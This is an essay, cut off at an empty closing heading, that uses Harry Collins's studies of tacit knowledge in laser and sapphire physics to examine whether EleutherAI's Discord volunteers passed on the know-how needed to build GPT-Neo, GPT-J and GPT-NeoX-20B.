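# Online research collectives such as EleutherAI as tests of whether tacit knowledge travels without co-location

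## Tacit knowledge and what would count as a test of it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that can pass between people through contact but that nobody has put, or nobody can put, into words, formulas or diagrams. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. Since the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins has used it to explain why competent physicists often build the apparatus described in a paper and find that it does not work. Visiting the laboratory that published the paper often solves the problem. Collins concluded that some scientific knowledge moves only with the scientists who have it, and that co-location, or working in the same place, can pass on knowledge that print cannot.

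EleutherAI looks like a counterexample. This research group formed in July 2020 on Discord, a text and voice chat service. Most of its members were volunteers, and many had never met. They set out to reproduce GPT-3, a language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text) that the company OpenAI had described in a paper but had not released. Few organisations at the time knew how to build a large language model, but EleutherAI's members built several. Other groups that worked through Discord, Slack (a workplace chat service) and GitHub (a site for sharing and editing code) produced research tools and results on AI safety in much the same way.

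These cases do not clearly show that tacit knowledge travelled. The members may have taught each other the craft online, brought it with them from elsewhere, or found that there was less of it than outsiders supposed.

### The TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but higher pressure tends to make the electric discharge that excites the gas collapse into a spark. The Canadians avoided this by sending the discharge across the laser's axis in pulses too short for a spark to form. The device was not large and cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

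*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later held interviews at the five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. Most British physicists had heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A journal article followed in June, and papers citing it then came out at about thirteen a quarter. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article gives enough to prove that its authors have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

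Everyone who succeeded in building the laser had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working one. Either they visited it and followed up by telephone, or someone moved between the two laboratories for a while, as happened in four of the twelve links Collins mapped. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home phoned or visited again. A go-between could not pass on the skill unless he had built the laser himself. Collins heard of two cases in which people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but no laser of his own, and they failed.

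The laboratories with working lasers could not simply give others instructions, because they did not know which details mattered. One of them provided equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group could not manage the machining and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

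Some builders of the laser went wrong by assuming that the capacitor's position did not matter. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold this large, heavy component close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put it on the bench, the usual place for something heavy. Their connecting wire was therefore too long, its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes of current) was too high, and the laser would not fire, even though the diagram was correct. *The Face-to-Face Principle*, by Collins, Evans and colleagues, describes how builders for a time copied the frame from each other without needing to understand its purpose.

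The study makes a strong case that reading was not enough. Its case for co-location is weaker, because laboratories combined visits with telephone calls and Collins reports no successful builder who had only telephoned. One American university group came close to trying to build with only telephone contact. It worked from an unusually full article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and began by telephoning the authors. After the call it switched from aluminium electrodes to graphite ones. Collins wrote before the outcome was known. He also noted that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise, and that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find what he was looking for.

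### The Q of sapphire

A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature, and laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russian measurements, though the Western attempts had taken up only part of that time. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. It was also possible that Moscow had better crystals.

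In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned for a week in the summer of 1999 with a different crystal, and in mid-June he and the Glasgow physicists measured a Q above 100 million. A sample grown in America gave a similar result. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

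An email like the one about the faulty crystal would have discredited many scientific claims. The Glasgow physicists believed the email, although they had not yet seen a high Q in Moscow or at home. They had, however, watched Checkhov at the bench. When he suggested a small change, the reading improved, and when he warned that a change would make things worse, it did. He preferred a quick sandwich to a meal out, and on the 1999 visit the group worked ninety hours in a week. Trust therefore came before success, and Collins argues that success depended on it, because only people who believe a result is real will keep trying through enough failures to reach it. Someone who thought riding a bicycle took one minute to learn would fall off a few times and conclude that nobody could do it.

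Much of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to state afterwards. They learned to pump down the vacuum chamber for half as long on trial runs and save the best vacuum for the last one, to hang the crystal from a very short loop, and to use fine Chinese silk thread instead of steel piano wire. Above all, they learned to be patient. The group would once have accepted a figure that came up several times in a morning, but Checkhov varied the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a figure.

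The Moscow physicists' book had already recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a short loop, which a reader could easily have taken for a schematic. But the physicists had no vocabulary for the amount of fat to use. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow notebooks eventually recorded whose grease was on which thread, because some people's skin worked well and other people's hardly at all.

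Even in this case, visits were not the only possible way to learn to repeat the measurement. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire. Collins also thought that published papers could be more helpful than they were. He proposed that authors state how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it still took, so that readers would know how long to persevere.

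### How a language model is trained

Applying these ideas to machine learning takes some vocabulary. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, often billions of them. To train it, engineers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly it did. For a text of N tokens,

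loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t*, given the tokens before it),

so that a model which puts high probability on what actually comes next has a low loss. After each batch of text an algorithm works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest form of the rule, new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient, where the gradient is that list of sensitivities and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

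A person has to choose the step size η, along with the batch size, the shape of the model and the mixture of text. If the step is too large, the loss can shoot up and never recover, and if it is too small, the money runs out before the model is fully trained. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks, and some will fail in that time, so the team regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which it can restart. Knowing what to do when the loss jumps on the ninth day is different from knowing the short equations above, and is a good candidate for tacit knowledge.

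### What passes by contact

In the sapphire paper, Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. His examples come from physics, but equivalents from model training are easy to invent.

Concealed knowledge consists of details that people could write down but withhold, or leave out because a journal has no room. For example, a company might publish its model's size and test scores but not how its engineers filtered the text. Mismatched salience occurs when the expert doesn't know what the learner needs to be told and the learner doesn't know what to ask. An engineer who always shuffles documents before training would gladly say so, but the learner, whose model is doing badly, asks only about the learning rate.

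Ostensive knowledge is what a person can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not by describing it. For example, an experienced researcher might show a newcomer two jagged stretches of a loss curve and say that one is harmless and the other means stopping the run. After a dozen such curves, the newcomer begins to see the difference. Pointing at a curve works over a shared screen, but judging grease on a thread would be much harder that way. Unrecognized knowledge is a habit whose importance the expert does not realize. An engineer might have a restart script that happens to skip the batch of text that came just before a crash. She thinks of the script as housekeeping, but it keeps her runs stable, and a colleague who borrows it gets the benefit without either of them knowing.

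Collins's last category, uncognized or uncognizable knowledge, covers things people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their own language. People learn these things through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. In machine learning, the closest equivalent may be research taste, the judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. A researcher with this taste sees an odd number, feels that it is a bug and not a discovery, and is usually right. Collins found no transfer of this kind of knowledge between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general culture of physics.

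Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* later regrouped all this into three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what bodies can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is the know-how held in a group's shared practice and judgement, which a newcomer learns by taking part. Secrets and mismatched salience are both relational. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* adds that much of what the laser builders knew was relational too, but warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner until somebody spells out the relational part. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much to people who train models through a keyboard. The relational and collective kinds matter a great deal, but they lead to different expectations about learning at a distance. A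 patient person in a chat channel might well supply missing relational details one question at a time. Collective knowledge should be the kind that needs a shared room, if any does.

Philosophers have criticised both ends of the scheme. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, questions whether the short wire on the early lasers was knowledge, since nobody knew anything about the wire and its length was a feature of the copying. His doubt matters in practice because software is so easy to copy. Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the idea of knowledge that belongs to a collective and prefers an account of how socially trained people understand and interpret one another. Turner and Collins seem to disagree more about where such know-how resides than about whether newcomers have to pick it up in the company of others.

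### Four questions for each case

Collins has since hardened his position. Collins and colleagues hold that all human communication is either face to face or rooted in communication that was, and they count video calls as remote. They do not claim that every single piece of sound knowledge needs a meeting, so one successful Discord project would not refute them. It would challenge them only if its members had needed a good deal of each other's tacit knowledge and had got it at a distance. Four questions help to establish whether that happened:

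1. Was the know-how unpublished at the time?
2. Did the learners lack in-person contact with people who had it?
3. Was there an outside measure of success?
4. Could prior skill, published papers or donated hardware explain the result?

The test depends on when a technique was published, because tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time. People come to understand a technique, write it up, and eventually sell it as a ready-made device. If a group trains a model by a method that three papers explained the year before, its success shows only that it could learn from published work. For programmers, the published record includes code, blog posts and public chat logs as well as papers. Partial publication is harder to judge, as with the pork fat, where the ingredient was in print but the quantity was not.

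In-person contact is easy to overlook because it may have happened years earlier. The physicists who first detected a gravitational wave spent five months analysing the signal largely by email and teleconference, but Collins and colleagues point out that this followed decades of conferences and workshops. Collins himself has worked with someone without any earlier contact. He and the psychologist Arthur Reber, who had never met or read each other's work, wrote a joint paper in about 600 email exchanges over three months. Each learned something of the other's way of thinking. The correspondence also nearly collapsed once or twice, partly because Reber kept explaining things that Collins already knew, a problem Collins suspects they would have fixed by talking in the same room.

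Nobody can tell whether a skill has been passed on without an outside measure of success. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had no such sign when he studied the early gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists still disagreed about whether a working detector should register anything. Language models are closer to the laser, because anyone can measure the loss on text that the model has not seen, or compare its score on a standard set of test questions with a published one. It is harder to check an explanation of what goes on inside a model, or a judgement that a line of safety research is promising, because, as with the detectors, there is less agreement about what a correct result would look like.

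Prior training or donated hardware might also explain a collective's success. Collins and colleagues cite prior training to discount a much-cited study of engineers from several firms who designed a rocket engine while working apart. Rocket engines were decades old by then, and the engineers may have learned most of what they needed to share before the project began. This objection is fair but needs a limit, because every adult learned to speak face to face, and counting all earlier learning would rule out every example. The useful test is whether the learners had already met people with the particular know-how being studied. As for hardware, a free supercomputer can explain how a group without unusual skill built a large model, and it may come with support staff who teach as they help.

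Software is probably an easier case than a laser. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not make it fire, and gave up. A copied file is identical to the original, so it preserves its author's habits, including any the author never noticed. Checkhov, in Moscow, could not inspect the thread used in Glasgow, but someone learning to use a program can run it, compare the output with the author's, and post the error message so that an expert on another continent sees exactly what the learner sees.

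An online group may therefore succeed because somebody had already turned the know-how into code, in which case little tacit knowledge had to travel. But the code may come without the data or behave differently on other machines, and a group can't make twenty attempts in three weeks if each run takes a month of computing. A script also doesn't show why a setting has its value, or what to change for a model ten times the size. The most informative cases are those in which the members had no working code to copy, or needed to go beyond the code they had.

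## EleutherAI's Discord server as a public laboratory

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023, but it still does most of its work on its Discord server. Anyone can join, read the research channels and reply. A stranger can therefore do part of what the Glasgow physicists did with Checkhov, which was to watch a skilled person work and see what he did when things went wrong.

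Five members wrote the fullest description of how the server works, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), for a workshop on research collaboration. They urged other machine-learning researchers to do more of their work in public. They also credited openness with much of the group's success, though they had helped build the group and were hardly neutral.

### Channels, text and the public-by-default rule

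The server has no formal membership, so people are members if they consider themselves members. It consists mainly of general channels, which range from casual chat to technical discussion, and project channels for coordinating work in progress. A few private channels are for administration and moderation. Anyone can read the other channels, including those for research discussion, unless there is a reason to close them.

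Phang and colleagues compared the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people working. They admitted that having few general channels made discussion chaotic, but thought it also helped members hear about work they would not have looked for.

Members type almost all of their research discussion. In 2022 the exceptions were a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups and a casual weekly chat. Typing lets people on opposite sides of the world work together without being awake at the same time and, unlike an unrecorded call, leaves a record that newcomers and people who missed the discussion can search.

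Searching a written record does little about mismatched salience, because a learner who doesn't know what to ask doesn't know what to search for either. Following a channel's conversations is more useful. When an engineer tells a colleague that she has reshuffled the training data, a newcomer who would never have asked about shuffling learns about it too. But the channel contains only what people type. It will usually lack unrecognized knowledge, such as a habit whose importance the expert does not realize, unless that knowledge is in code the expert shares.

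The community is fairly small. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members in late 2026, with participants in over 30 countries. EleutherAI says that its regular workforce consists of 15 full-time and part-time staff and about a dozen volunteers and outside collaborators, and that the server does not distinguish strongly between them.

### From a chat remark to an announcement

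According to Phang and colleagues, a typical project begins when a new paper or an earlier project gives a member an idea. The member tries some experiments alone and, if others take an interest, recruits volunteers. Once the plan is clear enough, the group can ask for time on EleutherAI's shared processors and may get its own channel. When the project is finished, someone announces it to the whole server.

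The group's first project, the language model GPT-Neo, roughly followed this course, although it began before the server existed. EleutherAI's *FAQ* dates it to 3 July 2020, when Connor Leahy posted a link to a new paper on another Discord server and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically". Leahy still had free access to TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, from an earlier attempt to build a large model. A few enthusiasts began experimenting on them, so the solo stage was already a group effort. They filled the other server's channels with talk of the project and then set up their own.

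EleutherAI's first-anniversary post (2021) reprinted some of the server's messages. In January 2021 Stella Biderman, a mathematician and AI researcher, told everyone on the server that the cloud company CoreWeave would lend the processors for a much larger model. In return CoreWeave wanted prominent thanks, a smaller version that would be easier to run, and the publication of the weights, but no money. She directed anyone who wanted to help to the #gpt-neo channel or the code on GitHub. In March Sid Black, who had founded the server with Leahy and Gao, announced the first two trained models to the whole server and invited people to message him if they had trouble running them.

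Members also read the channels of projects they are not on to keep up with the work, and sometimes offer to help with a problem. Nora Belrose got involved after a friend told her about research in one of these channels. She took over the Tuned Lens, a stalled project on reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers, and expanded it into several new projects.

Researchers outside EleutherAI have described some of the same arrangements. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, one of them from EleutherAI. That developer said that volunteers ran their own projects in their own channels, and that when staff had no time for a good suggestion, they might ask the person who made it to take charge of it. The core team kept the final say over its two main software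 libraries because many people relied on them and a careless change could break their work.

### What a newcomer can see

Much of the chat that EleutherAI has reprinted concerns problems too small for a paper. While building GPT-Neo, Black complained that two commands with almost the same name did different things. Gao reported that a program kept crashing until he moved one line to the beginning of the file, and that this happened with only one Python installation. Collins would class these details as concealed knowledge, since anyone could write them down but no journal would print them. Gao's rearranged file is a little like the metal frame on the early TEA lasers, in that it would work for people who copied it without knowing why the line had to come first.

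Members also talk about their failures. In late 2021 they began training GPT-NeoX-20B, their largest model, and wanted to keep every checkpoint, but forgot to arrange enough storage. They kept the run going and planned to move files by hand to another disk when space ran low. EleutherAI recalled in a history of its second year that they forgot to do this more than once, and the run crashed. The team had made the live record of the run public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. The first outsider to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

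Some of the ideas in the chat are only half worked out, so a reader can see how someone explores an idea before knowing whether it works. A member posting as AI_WAIFU, for example, suggested a solution to a problem in decision theory. An agent that adds up the value of its choices over every world it might be in gets no usable answer if the value in some worlds is unlimited. AI_WAIFU proposed rescaling the outcomes in each world separately, so that the best available policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An agent unsure whether its world was finite or infinite would then take both possibilities into account. AI_WAIFU admitted to having proved nothing.

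Phang and colleagues thought Discord's association with gaming kept the tone light and made people more willing to share guesses, implementation details and negative results. Members tease one another and compete. When Phang posted an image-recognition program that was two tokens shorter than the previous record, Gao replied with a shorter one. But EleutherAI chose these excerpts partly to amuse, and they contain little serious disagreement. They show almost nothing of how an experienced researcher tells a beginner that an idea is not worth pursuing, which is probably one of the main ways people pass on research taste.

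### Lurking and taking part

EleutherAI has run reading groups for beginners in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Phang and colleagues mention an alignment group whose curriculum was adapted from an existing course. Otherwise the server is meant for research, not introductory lessons. In its early FAQ, EleutherAI welcomed beginners to lurk, meaning to read without posting, and to discuss subjects they already knew, but sent people with basic questions to other servers. In late 2026 it still asked people who wanted to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". The rule makes sense if experts are the main attraction, since they might leave if they spent their time explaining what a neural network is.

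The anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger described a more active way to learn, which they called legitimate peripheral participation. In their account, newcomers start at the edge of a working group with simple, low-risk tasks that the group needs done. They pick up its vocabulary and habits as they go and gradually move on to more central work. A lurker on EleutherAI's server is at the edge of the group but has no such task.

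Some lurkers became contributors. Laurence Golding, a web developer, arrived from a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, began by reading and within about five months had helped to develop training software, written papers and maintained the website. Shivanshu Purohit began by observing in 2020, and was one of the three people due to run EleutherAI's non-profit institute when it was announced. In a profile that Biderman posted, Mohammad Aflah Khan recalled that he saw researchers whose papers he admired chatting on the server and decided to join some projects. Golding's month of data work resembles what Lave and Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation.

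Phang and colleagues also reported anecdotally that a few people with little background in computer science and no research experience had become core contributors or led projects within weeks. If so, they may have learned a great deal on the server, or they may have arrived with useful skills. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers in other fields. Wes Brown, who helped with the network for GPT-NeoX-20B, already knew high-performance computing when he joined.

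All of these people stayed long enough for EleutherAI to quote them. Its retrospectives don't include people who read for a month, understood little and left, though such people seem to have been common. The EleutherAI developer whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed said that outside contributions to the group's training library were rare because they required so much expertise, and that they came from people who used the library professionally. In May 2026 EleutherAI acknowledged that many people without research experience had been joining the server and offering to help, but that it had no good way to bring them into projects. Being able to read everything had evidently not been enough for these newcomers, and EleutherAI set up a mentored summer programme to involve them.

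Nobody seems to have tested any of this against the server's archive. Linåker and colleagues relied on interviews, and nearly everything else comes from EleutherAI's members. A study of the messages could follow newcomers for several months, including those who later left, and see whether their questions and suggestions improved. This is feasible in principle, since *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) collected about two billion messages from more than 3,000 public Discord servers, although it noted that difficulty in getting data had limited academic research on the platform. EleutherAI itself once considered adding Discord logs to its collection of training text, but decided against it because users might not expect their conversations to end up in a public dataset and because collecting them would probably break Discord's terms of service. Anyone who joins the server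 can read the archive, but copying all of it for research would raise the same objections.

### More closed groups, and the costs of openness

Other open research groups kept more of their discussion private. BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM, worked through an invitation-only Slack that outsiders could not read, according to Phang and colleagues. Joining was still fairly easy, since Linåker and colleagues report that the organisers followed 200 to 300 targeted invitations with an open call that drew about 1,000 people. Participants split into working groups, but Hugging Face, the company coordinating the project, had final authority.

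LAION, a volunteer group known for its large collections of captioned images, told Falling Walls, a German science foundation, that its public Discord server had more than 25,000 members. But Phang and colleagues wrote that LAION used private threads heavily and did much of its research on a second, private server until the work was ready to show. A newcomer to the public server would have missed many of the early mistakes and discarded ideas.

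EleutherAI experienced a limited form of this arrangement in 2022, when several leaders left and many of the remaining members did most of their research elsewhere. As the server became quieter, more people moved their work off it. Biderman concluded that visible research had been a large part of the server's appeal. She opened a channel for her own project and persuaded two other researchers to run theirs on the server. Activity recovered, but Biderman had also helped contributors find part-time funding, and Stability AI had provided support, so it is hard to say how much the public channels contributed.

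Phang and colleagues acknowledged that working in public with volunteers also caused problems. Volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. They wrote that the group had so far attracted enough enthusiastic people to cope, but would need better ways to reward good work. Outsiders could also take an idea from the chat and publish it first without giving credit, and a company or a well-funded university laboratory could carry it out faster than volunteers could. Members responded by citing their own tweets in papers and writing up informal findings on the group's blog. This did not always work, and they accepted the remaining losses as a consequence of working openly.

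EleutherAI was less able to prevent someone from posting information that should not be public, such as a technique with harmful uses. It could think carefully before releasing a finished model, but it could not review every message as carefully, so it relied on members to be responsible. When Leahy left to start Conjecture, an AI safety company, EleutherAI's written history included a joke that he could now legally force his employees not to share "infohazards", or information that is dangerous to spread.

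## Volunteers build GPT-3-style models, 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI's members set out in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. They never trained a model that large, but by February 2022 they had released four smaller ones: two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters; GPT-J, with 6 billion; and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion. Phang and colleagues wrote that each was the largest public English-language model of its type when it came out, leaving aside an 11-billion-parameter model that performed very badly.

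OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's dimensions and many of its training settings. But OpenAI did not release the training text or the software that split training across many processors, and the paper didn't explain how to keep a long training run going. The volunteers had to deal with these gaps one at a time.

### Mesh TensorFlow on donated chips

Leahy had earlier tried to replicate GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on Google's TPUs. EleutherAI (2021) called the attempt his "GPT-2 misadventures" and didn't expect to get very far with the leftover chips. At the time, using TPUs meant using TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The planned models were too big for one chip, so the group needed Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure add-on that splits a model's calculations across many chips.

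EleutherAI's *Onboarding*, an early guide for new members, called the Mesh TensorFlow library "very badly documented". Its writers said they were "slightly out of our depth" and knew of only about three public models built with it. They asked anyone with experience of the library to get in touch.

The volunteers' most urgent problem was that their GPT-2-sized models had a higher loss than they should have, although the training text was supposedly the same as OpenAI's. Phil Wang, a programmer in the group, prepared the data again and got the same poor loss, so the data did not seem to be at fault. Members then started work on generating text from the model to check whether it was really worse than it should be or the program was misreporting the loss. They had not found the cause when they wrote the guide.

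Their other problem was speed. The group scaled up OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 and estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take 192 days to train on 2,048 TPU cores, if the chips worked at perfect efficiency. Their own programs ran well below the efficiency that Colin Raffel, who had led work on Google's T5 language models, said was possible. They inferred from Raffel's figure that the fault was probably theirs, much as the Glasgow physicists learned from the Moscow measurements that sapphire could perform better. The guide suggested reading the library's own model code to find out what EleutherAI was doing differently. A British physicist whose laser didn't work would have needed a visit to make that kind of comparison.

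The group learned enough to train the two GPT-Neo models, then left them in storage for months. Members saw them as practice for something much larger and worried more about the code's many faults. When they released the models in March 2021, Black announced that the group would mostly stop working on that code. They had learned to use Mesh TensorFlow well enough for models of under 3 billion parameters, and avoided its remaining problems by switching to other tools. Leahy admitted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that building such a model was "very, very hard", though the group still hoped to release one similar to GPT-3 as early as August.

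### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training text only in outline. Members of EleutherAI picked up a few more details from a video about the model. According to their notes, training on web pages alone had hurt the results badly, and mixing in a small amount of another kind of text gave most of the benefit. They also noted that OpenAI was being vague about how it split up the training, to "keep everything safe". This is concealed knowledge in Collins's sense, and EleutherAI's members learned some of it from the video without visiting OpenAI.

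The obvious source of text was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but members found its ready-made text versions "horrendous", so they decided to collect their own dataset from many sources and called it the Pile. Much of the work was tedious. Converting a PDF to text could leave page numbers in the middle of sentences, mangle formulas and run columns together. Words hyphenated at the end of a line sometimes came out with doubled letters and sometimes didn't, so no simple rule would repair them all. Members also began building a test to compare programs that extract text from web pages, covering different languages and kinds of site. The guide asked contributors to package their code so that a single command would regenerate the data.

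This work needed patience and some skill, but it is a weak test of whether tacit knowledge travels, because a volunteer did not need an expert to see from the output whether a program had garbled a page. It was harder to judge which sources, in what proportions, would make a good model.

EleutherAI published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, code, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The Pile does not replicate OpenAI's data for GPT-3, which came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Black and colleagues thought this difference was almost certainly the biggest unknown in any comparison with GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, confirmed privately that it had used the Pile to train Jurassic-1, a model about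 as large as GPT-3.

### GPT-J and a copying mistake

A worldwide shortage delayed the graphics processors (GPUs) that CoreWeave had promised in January 2021. In the meantime, Ben Wang and others wrote new training software for the TPUs using JAX, a newer Google library that had become practical since the GPT-Neo work began. EleutherAI recalled that getting the TPUs to work took much less time than with Mesh TensorFlow because JAX had fewer pitfalls. Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J in June 2021.

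One change from GPT-3's design made GPT-J faster to train. Each layer of a GPT-style model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 runs the two parts in turn. When a model is split across chips, the chips must stop and add up their partial results after each part. GPT-J runs both parts at once and adds the results, which halves the number of stops. This made Wang's software about 15 per cent faster, with about the same loss early in training.

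No standard paper described GPT-J's design. The GPT-NeoX-20B team knew it from Wang's code and from Wang himself, who is credited as a contributor to the larger model. Even so, they made a mistake in copying it. The design includes a step called layer normalisation (LN), which rescales the numbers going into each part. For an input x, GPT-J computes

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x)),

so both parts share one normalisation. The larger model instead computes

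x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x)),

with a separately trained normalisation for each. Black and colleagues noticed this too far into the run to start again. They later tried both versions on small models and found no difference.

Like the laser builders, the team had copied a design without knowing which details mattered. It could at least test doubtful details on small models, which took little compute, but only after it had committed to the large run.

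### CoreWeave's hardware

CoreWeave wanted know-how in addition to the terms that Biderman had announced on the server. Leahy explains in Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that the company planned to buy GPUs and rent them to people training large models, but had no machine-learning engineers to work out what those customers would need. EleutherAI would find out by testing the equipment. CoreWeave's staff helped with the infrastructure, but by Leahy's account the volunteers knew more about training language models than their sponsor did.

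The finished cluster had twelve servers with eight GPUs each, connected by InfiniBand, a high-speed network. Members had not worked with InfiniBand before, and the first results were poor. They timed small operations separately, rebuilt the software environment and tried again. EleutherAI recalled that it took two weeks to get the system working well.

The network mattered because no single GPU could hold the model. At two bytes each, its 20 billion parameters take up about 40 gigabytes, which would fill one GPU before the training software stored anything else. The team used published methods to split each layer between two GPUs and divide the layers into four groups. One copy of the model therefore occupied the eight GPUs of one server, and the twelve servers trained twelve copies on different text. GPUs working on the same copy exchange data constantly, so keeping them inside one server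 meant the network was needed only to combine the copies' results, which takes less communication. In tests, the team found that this arrangement worked best on its hardware. With it, each GPU sustained 117 trillion operations a second, a little over a third of its rated maximum.

This skill came from academic research as well as trial and error. Quentin Anthony, a doctoral student at Ohio State University, told the podcast Latent Space that he joined when the team was having trouble scaling up the training. He said the problem was very similar to the subject of his PhD, so he "jumped in". His CV (Anthony 2023) shows research on communication between GPUs from May 2019, but dates his role at EleutherAI from January 2022. The run was under way by mid-November 2021. He may have helped informally before taking the role, or arrived after the two weeks of work on the network and improved a system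 that was already running. Black and colleagues list him among the five people who built the training infrastructure.

Training crashed repeatedly because the team had forgotten to allow for checkpoint storage, an oversight that had little to do with tacit knowledge. The software saved the model every 500 steps over a run of 150,000 steps. At 40 gigabytes or more each, those 300 checkpoints needed at least 12 terabytes. Anyone on the team could have worked this out, but nobody did before they "pressed go". EleutherAI wrote that members had completed their final readiness checks and that nobody had objected. An engineer who had once filled a disk with checkpoints would probably have asked about storage. The team never really solved the problem and just repaired the damage after each crash.

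### Which settings were already public

Black and colleagues could do only one large training run, so they could not try many settings at full size. They took many of their choices from other people's publications and based the rest on small experiments or earlier EleutherAI models.

| Setting | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Batch of about 3.15 million tokens | OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 |
| Learning rate | Estimated from OpenAI's rates for models of 13 and 175 billion parameters |
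| Starting values for most parameters | A method published in 2019 |
| Starting values for the feed-forward output layers | Wang's software for GPT-J |
| Attention and feed-forward parts run together | GPT-J |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of marking word order, on a quarter of each token's numbers | A published method, with the fraction taken from GPT-J and checked in early experiments |
| Weight decay of 0.01, a slight pull of parameters towards zero | Small experiments |
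| Division of the model among GPUs | Published methods, with the numbers found by testing on CoreWeave's servers |
| Division of text into tokens | A method like GPT-2's, retrained on the Pile and changed to handle long runs of spaces in code |

GPT-3 alternates ordinary layers with "sparse" ones, in which each token attends to only some of the others. EleutherAI used only ordinary layers because they were simpler to program.

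The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B contains an error that could mislead anyone trying to copy the model. The main text gives the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the full list of settings in the appendix gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times as high. The list must be right, because according to the text the rate fell to a tenth of its starting value, and the final rate in the list is 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. A reader who worked from the text alone would train the model far too slowly. EleutherAI had also released the settings as a file that its software could read, so a reader who used that file would avoid the error.

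Black and colleagues borrowed training settings from GPT-3 but changed the model's design, data and tokenization. They said the settings were therefore "almost certainly" no longer ideal, and might never have been. They had learned enough to train a good model, but could not tell how much the best settings would have improved it.

### A second pass over the data

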